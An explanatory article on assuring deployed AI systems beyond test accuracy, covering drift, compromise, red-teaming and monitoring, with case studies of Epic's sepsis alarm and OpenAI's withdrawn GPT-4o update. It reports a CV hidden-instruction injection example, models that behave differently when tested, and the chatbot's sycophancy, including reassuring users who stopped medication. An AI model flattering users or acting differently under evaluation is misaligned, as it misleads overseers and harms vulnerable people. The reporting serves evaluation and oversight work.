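# Assurance of deployed AI beyond accuracy: monitoring for drift and compromise, and continued red-teaming

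## Why a test score does not settle whether an AI system can be trusted in use

AI assurance means establishing that an AI system is fit for a particular use and checking that it stays fit while people rely on it. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and government offices usually adopt a system because it did well on a test. The developer runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand cases with known answers and reports the share it gets right as the model's accuracy. This figure is easy to produce and compare, but it describes only one model, on one collection of cases, at one time. People later use the system on other cases, perhaps after the model has been modified, and occasionally an opponent tries to make it fail. Some errors also harm the people who depend on the system far more than other errors do.

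### The main terms

The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. The claim must be a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property, and it must specify the conditions and period in which it applies. A bare statement that a model is 96% accurate specifies neither. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats assurance as the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

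Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is fit for a stated use and will remain so. A hospital has assurance for a model that reads X-rays when it can show an inspector how the model performed on the hospital's own patients, why those results support the way radiologists use it, and that last month's results are consistent with them. The requirement that a system remain fit needs the most work. ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly exclude services operated on an ongoing basis, and many AI products are such services.

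An acceptance criterion is a condition a system must meet to enter or stay in use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest one for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answer questions. Under their proposal, a company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to serving customers.

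Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, such as when a clinic for adults begins to admit children. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, such as when a new tax law changes the right answer to a question that customers still ask in the same words. Writers on machine learning often use the two terms interchangeably, which *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticises. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for drift detection, uses the narrower definition given here. That definition is more helpful in practice because data drift is visible in the inputs, while concept drift may leave them unchanged.

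Compromise is deliberate interference with a model, its data or its inputs that makes the model serve someone else's ends. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV so that a screening model ranks it first. Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. A bank might pay testers to try to make its chatbot disclose a stranger's balance. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates red-teaming from model testing and field testing in its ARIA evaluation programme. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, and field testing puts it in front of human users in realistic settings.

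Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's inputs, outputs, performance or integrity after it has entered use. For example, a lender might compare each month's loan applications with those in its training data. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" just as broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and justify it on the grounds that controlled tests cannot reproduce real use.

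### What the test measures and what the user depends on

Let f₀ be the model that the developer tested, and P₀ the distribution of cases in the test: which inputs X turn up, how often, and with which correct answers Y. A loss function L puts a cost on each answer. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer 0, the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The test estimates

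R₀ = E[ L(f₀(X), Y) ], where (X, Y) follows P₀

and E stands for the average. A user at some later time t depends on

Rₜ = E[ L(fₜ(X), Y) ], where (X, Y) follows Pₜ.

R₀ is a fair guide to Rₜ as long as f and P stay the same. Drift changes P. Because P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the change can be in the inputs, P(X), which is data drift, in the correct answers to given inputs, P(Y | X), which is concept drift, or in both. Compromise changes f or the inputs. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to alter what the model learns, which produces a different f. The applicant with the white text chooses the input X without changing f.

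The model can also change without any malice. A system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider updated the underlying model without announcing it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, concludes from this that a single evaluation at release cannot be enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, evidence, and an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. In the notation above, the envelope specifies which f and P the evidence covers. When the model, its document collection or its tools change, the existing evidence no longer supports the claim.

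An opponent makes the average itself the wrong thing to look at. Suppose that one input in a million causes a bank's model to approve a fraudulent transfer. With inputs picked at random, the flaw adds one millionth to the error rate, and no affordable test would notice it. A thief who knows the input will send it every time. What counts then is the worst case,

max L(fₜ(x), y) over all inputs x that the opponent can produce,

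and red-teamers search for it. Their results are lopsided. One successful attack proves that the worst case is bad, but a week of failed attacks proves only that these testers did not find a way in with the time and tools they had.

Pan and colleagues note that, even without an attacker, random testing may rarely produce the conditions that account for most of the risk. They advise testers to create those conditions on purpose, for example by injecting faults or bad weather. Random testing is especially weak for robotaxis, whose worst failures are very rare.

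Even an unchanged f need not be one fixed function, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation in agents. They took 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, and ran each one five times on every task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool failures. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. An agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks and passes the rest has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. A manager can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but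 can't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail any task.

Over those two years accuracy rose steadily. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the agents' ability to judge their own chances of success, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The newest models did state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules. Results from two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are limited evidence of how wide the gap between accuracy and reliability is in general, but they are enough to show that a buyer cannot infer reliability from an accuracy score.

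A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For such a model, R₀ may be misleading on the first day of use, before any drift.

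### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a model is right on 98% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the total during testing, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 96.6%. If they later grow to 30% of the total, its accuracy falls to 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 89.6%, even though the model is unchanged and still as accurate on each kind of case.

| Per 1,000 cases | Rare cases 5% | Rare cases 30% |
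|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 950 | 700 |
| Errors on common cases | 19 | 14 |
| Rare cases | 50 | 300 |
| Errors on rare cases | 15 | 90 |
| All errors | 34 | 104 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 89.6% |

The number of errors has tripled, although a seven-point loss in accuracy sounds moderate. The harm may have increased even more. If an error on a common case causes 1 unit of harm and an error on a rare case causes 10, the total per thousand cases rises from 169 units to 914, more than five times as much. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because it counts every error equally. For the same reason, a hospital alarm for an uncommon condition can have high accuracy even when most of its alerts are false.

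Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. This measure is still an average, so a few catastrophes may barely change it. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a respectable score.

If a developer reported accuracy separately for common cases (98%) and rare cases (70%), buyers could work out in advance how a new mix would affect overall accuracy. With r as the share of rare cases, overall accuracy is 0.98 − 0.28r. The rare-case accuracy matters most once the mix has changed, but a test of 1,000 cases contains only 50 rare ones. Sampling error therefore leaves the 70% uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, while the overall accuracy is uncertain by only about one.

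*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), another NIST publication, offers better ways to estimate such uncertainty. It separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions (generalized accuracy), as ExecutiveGov reported. The distinction helps a buyer who expects more questions of the same kind, but not one whose users begin to ask different kinds of questions.

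### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy is still a sensible way to compare models if they are tested on the same cases under the same rules. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme that does this with common data, metrics and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers cannot see the test data, so the questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

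The ranking of models still depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a rival to the model above is right on 96% of common cases and 90% of rare ones. The rival is less accurate overall when 5% of cases are rare (95.7% against 96.6%), but more accurate when 30% are rare (94.2% against 89.6%). The order flips once rare cases pass about 9% of the total, so a buyer who expects them to exceed that share would do well to choose the model with the lower test score.

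A low score is good grounds for rejecting a model. If it does badly on representative cases, with no opponent and no drift, there is no reason to expect better in harder conditions. A high score is much weaker grounds for accepting one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and adds that how much is sufficient depends on who checks the output. An agent that is right 90% of the time may serve well as an assistant to someone who reviews its work, but be unacceptable where its answers take effect immediately.

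### From monitoring to assurance

Assurance requires rules for how to respond to what monitoring finds and who should act. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that organisations often lack such rules, so a dashboard can show that performance has slipped without prompting a decision. Alsayed proposes five states for a deployed system (deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated and blocked), each with a prescribed response. Alsayed also proposes a numerical score to help place systems in these states, but set its weights by judgement rather than calibration, and is affiliated with a firm in the assurance business. The states are more useful than the score, and an organisation can adopt them without it.

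Engineers of self-driving vehicles write a safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. (The general term, for claims of any kind, is an assurance case.) UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to attach safety performance indicators to the argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that an indicator is a metric with a threshold, and that a particular claim in the safety case depends on which side of the threshold the metric falls. According to a presentation by Carlson on live safety cases, the claim is potentially invalid when the metric crosses the threshold.

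Suppose the buyer of the model with the changing mix requires 95% accuracy. Since accuracy is 0.98 − 0.28r, where r is the share of rare cases, the model meets this criterion as long as rare cases stay below about 10.7% of the total. The share of rare cases can therefore serve as an indicator. It is convenient to monitor because staff only have to recognise rare cases and need not wait to learn the right answers. If monitoring puts the share at 12%, the evidence no longer supports the claim of 95% accuracy. The assurance plan should already name the person who decides what to do then and state which actions that person may take, such as sending all rare cases to a human or suspending the system until the developer has retrained it.

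The 10.7% threshold is valid only if the 98% and 70% figures still hold. Concept drift or compromise could lower either figure even if the mix of cases did not change, so someone also has to remeasure both periodically on new cases with known answers.

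## A hospital sepsis alarm: good scores, many false alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) links it to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so hospitals want a warning before a doctor or nurse has noticed anything. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to give that warning. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

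The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, using entries in the record such as vital signs and laboratory results. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

### Version 1 in other people's hospitals

Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

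In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Hospitals buy an alarm to catch patients whom doctors have not treated with antibiotics in good time, and the model flagged such a patient in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

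Michigan's poor results were typical. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for version 1 from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Single sites scored between 0.54 and 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network, and University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes their results. The model did worst in the network's hospitals with the most sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the least sepsis, under 5%.

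Kamran and colleagues looked at when the model made its correct predictions. They calculated its AUROC three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. It was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (the usual first steps when someone suspects sepsis). University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicion. For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture thinks the patient may be infected, so a model that uses the order as an input can raise its score without detecting anything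 the doctor hadn't. Part of the fall in AUROC may be because an earlier cut-off leaves the model less data, but whatever the cause, an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted is of little use.

### The shutdown of April 2020

Michigan had already switched the alarm off once, in April 2020, before its researchers published these findings. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were complaining of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI stopped them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired that committee, blame the pandemic for the spurious alerts. It had changed which patients were in the hospital (data drift) and how likely a patient with a fever was to have bacterial sepsis (concept drift).

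*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Patient numbers fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%.

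Some of that increase occurred because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day among fewer patients, and the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who were there.

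The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the count does not establish that the extra alerts were wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave died or needed intensive care. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The episode is therefore good evidence that the alarm had stopped being useful to the nurses, but weaker evidence that its predictions had become less accurate.

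A hospital can count yesterday's alerts today, but it has to wait for diagnoses to calculate the AUROC. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts and need a plan for when the volume is high. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a governance committee monitor the model's performance and the mix of diagnoses, and that clinicians have an easy way to report odd behaviour. Statistical tests can also detect a change in the inputs, but in this case nurses reported the problem.

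### Why most alerts are false

Epic released a rebuilt model, version 2, in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a regression formula, and a hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each system had tuned the model. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which the researchers consider consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better on every measure, at every site and threshold. One of the four systems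 was Michigan, which had by then resumed using version 1 for its alerts.

To see what such a score means on a ward, we need three more quantities. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that sensitivity was 60%. At Michigan, that threshold gave a specificity of 83%, and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. For 10,000 such patients, these rates give the following figures.

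| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The alarm sounds for 1,876 patients, of whom 246 have sepsis, so the PPV is 13%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of patients who have the condition. With the Michigan figures this is 0.0246 / (0.0246 + 0.1630) = 0.13. The false alarm rate of 17% looks tolerable until one multiplies it by the 96% of patients who do not have sepsis.

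Accuracy is a misleading way to choose a sepsis alarm, because one that never sounds would score higher than this one. This alarm is right about 8,206 of the 10,000 patients (246 with sepsis and 7,960 without), which makes it 82% accurate. An alarm that never sounds would miss every case of sepsis but be right about all 9,590 patients without it, which would make it 96% accurate.

The AUROC avoids this problem, since a model that gives everyone the same score gets only 0.5, but it doesn't reflect how many patients don't have sepsis. An AUROC of 0.82 means that, on average, 18% of the patients without sepsis score higher than a patient with it. That is a respectable ranking, but at Michigan, 18% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis is about 1,700 people. The AUROC would be the same if there were only 100 patients without sepsis and 18 of them scored higher.

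Michigan's 32,642 encounters took place over four months. At this threshold the alarm would have flagged about 51 patients a day for staff to check, roughly seven of whom had sepsis. When most alerts are false, staff begin to dismiss them without much thought, which is known as alert fatigue, and can dismiss a true alert too. False alerts can also lead to needless tests and antibiotics, as Patel and colleagues note. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of around 60% might strike a meaningful balance between alert fatigue and better decisions, which is well above any PPV in the 2026 results.

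Even the 60% sensitivity overstates the alarm's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who became septic within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With these patients counted as missed, the alarm gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

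### One model, four hospitals

The other three sites were Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All results below use the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
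| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC but only the third-best PPV. Its alarm rarely goes off for patients without sepsis, but so few of its patients have sepsis that false alerts still outnumber true ones by four to one. If the same sensitivity and specificity held at OHSU, where sepsis is three and a half times as common, about half of all alerts would be true. Comparing the two hospitals by AUROC alone would mislead a buyer, because OHSU has the lower AUROC but a larger share of its alerts are true.

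The thresholds matter just as much for anyone installing the system. Copying Emory's threshold of 37 assumes that a score of 37 means the same thing at the new hospital, but Michigan would have had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch the same share of cases. Each site had tuned its own version, so there is no reason to expect the scores to be on the same scale, and a threshold recommended by another hospital is nearly useless.

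Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the AUROC varies so much between sites because the model is better at finding infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. Michigan and OHSU, the two sites made up only of a large referral hospital, had the lower scores. Dutta and colleagues' results from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, support this explanation. The AUROC there was 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients with sepsis are hard to tell from the others.

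About 68% of Dutta and colleagues' patients went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. These easy cases helped raise the overall AUROC to 0.89, just as common cases raise accuracy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, about 10% of whom had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants the alarm for its wards should ask for the AUROC among admitted patients.

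### Counting patients or counting predictions

All the headline figures so far count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a score every 15 minutes, and a nurse deals with alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the results change when each prediction is counted instead of each stay. It uses data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, where version 2 was running silently, without local tuning. About 3.3% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

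The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. When calculated per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, in which an alert mutes all further alerts for that patient for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

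These figures come from the same model and the same patients. To count per patient, the researchers took one score from each stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and the highest of the entire stay otherwise. To count per prediction, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

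A patient might come in on Monday, score above 25 every day and develop sepsis on Friday. The per-patient method counts this as one success, even though every alert from Monday to Thursday is false when predictions are scored individually, because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. The analyst can discard those alerts only by knowing when the sepsis began, which a nurse responding on Tuesday could not have known.

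Differences in length of stay also make the per-patient figure look better. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, while those with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days. A short stay gives the model few chances to raise a false alarm, so patients without sepsis look easier to recognise than they would if they stayed longer.

Tuttle and colleagues got their per-prediction figure of 0.62 by calculating an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaging the results, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Sepsis and high scores are both concentrated in the early hours, and that pattern raises the AUROC only when all hours are pooled. This may partly explain why Wong, Currey and colleagues, who also counted per prediction, found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, though their sites had also tuned the model.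 The 0.62 is best read as the result for one untuned model under one strict method.

Muting does harm because early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis. An alert at noon silences the alarm until 8 p.m., so if the patient deteriorates at 6 p.m., staff get no new alert. The AUROC of 0.53 somewhat overstates the harm, since the nurse who got the noon alert may well be watching that patient already. Still, a hospital that tests the model without muting and then turns muting on is using a different alarm from the one it tested.

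### Epic's replies

Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It told Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives. That is true of any alarm, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The AUROC of 0.63 covers all thresholds, so the choice of threshold does not affect it. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold for version 2 of the model at which more than half of the alerts were true.

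The dispute over the definition of sepsis has more substance. No single test identifies sepsis, so researchers must infer it from patients' records. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An independent study of version 1 that also used diagnostic codes found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, which suggests that the definition can greatly affect the measured accuracy.

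Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the scores of version 2, testing the model on 198,494 encounters under three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US regulators use for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the model was trained, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, the PPV was 6.8%, 11.4% and 5.9% respectively. Epic is therefore right that AUROCs cannot be compared across definitions, but at these thresholds most alerts were false under all three. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV, because it counted the fewest patients as septic.

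Epic also responded by replacing the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that it had made changes to improve accuracy and make alerts more meaningful to clinicians. The 2026 results largely support this. Patel and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.65 is for version 1, not version 2. The new model also depends much less on doctors' own suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

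Local tuning is the most promising of the replies. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters. At 60% sensitivity the PPV was 20%, or four false alerts for each true one. Tufts, where the model was untuned and sepsis was about equally common, had roughly six. The two hospital systems differ in other ways, so we can't credit tuning with the whole improvement. The 20% was also the top of the 14% to 20% range that Epic had found in its own validation of version 2. Epic's figures for the new model are honest, but they mean that at least four in five alerts were false.

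### Deciding whether the alarm is good enough

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having, because a missed case of sepsis may kill the patient, while checking a patient who turns out to be fine may take a nurse a few minutes. Its value depends on how many checks staff have time to make and what the hospital does with an alert. At the four sites in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. To find one patient who developed sepsis at any point in the stay, they would have had to handle 4 to 8. The same model might therefore work quite well for putting patients on a watch list but badly for sending pages that interrupt a doctor.

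Little is known about whether the alarm helps patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting a benefit from Epic's model, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. It was a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if nobody's treatment had improved. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their four-site study to test whether the alarm prevents deaths. A live alarm is also hard to test because an alert can prompt the orders that define a sepsis case.

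Patel and colleagues recommend running the model silently before showing anyone its alerts. This is called local validation when the aim is to measure performance on the hospital's own patients. Dutta and colleagues did a silent run for more than five months, recalculated the AUROC every week to look for drift, and found none. A silent run lets the hospital measure sensitivity, PPV and alerts per day for each ward at each threshold, with muting applied as it will be in practice. The hospital can then set an acceptance criterion that a head nurse would recognise, for example that the alarm should catch at least 60% of cases and send no ward more than ten alerts a day.

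The silent run has to come first, because it is hard to repeat later. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on the alarm for patient care and could not switch it off for a study.

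## A chatbot update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users had liked the update in trials, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example through answers that seem better to the person rating them but aren't.

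When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

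OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) went through the training, the checks and the decision to release. Willison (2025) had found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

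### What changed in training

OpenAI starts from a model pre-trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

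The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams reached much the same diagnosis, concluding that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

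### What the checks showed

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, A/B tests, safety tests and "vibe checks", its name for hands-on sessions by experienced staff. An offline evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of prompts before release. An A/B test gives the new version to a small group of real users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
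|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |

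The results for safety and daily return come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the others also appear in OpenAI's account. The two sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version.

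A chatbot's tone may be hard to separate from sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

OpenAI then had to decide whether its experts' misgivings outweighed the good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

### Five days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Complaints about absurd flattery started at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

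According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to the previous version, a late-March update that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost the gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the version before it, so a model can become more flattering in steps that each look small.

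Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn version was live for less than a week, so it can't account for most of these crises. If sycophancy contributed to them, the versions that stayed in use would have played a larger part than the withdrawn one.

### How approval comes to reward flattery

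The problem was in the loss function L, the rule that decides what counts as a good answer. The model had not drifted, and nobody had attacked it. OpenAI had tested the same model it released, partly on real users. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when they read it. It does not record harm that comes weeks later, for example if the answer encouraged them to quit their job without a plan.

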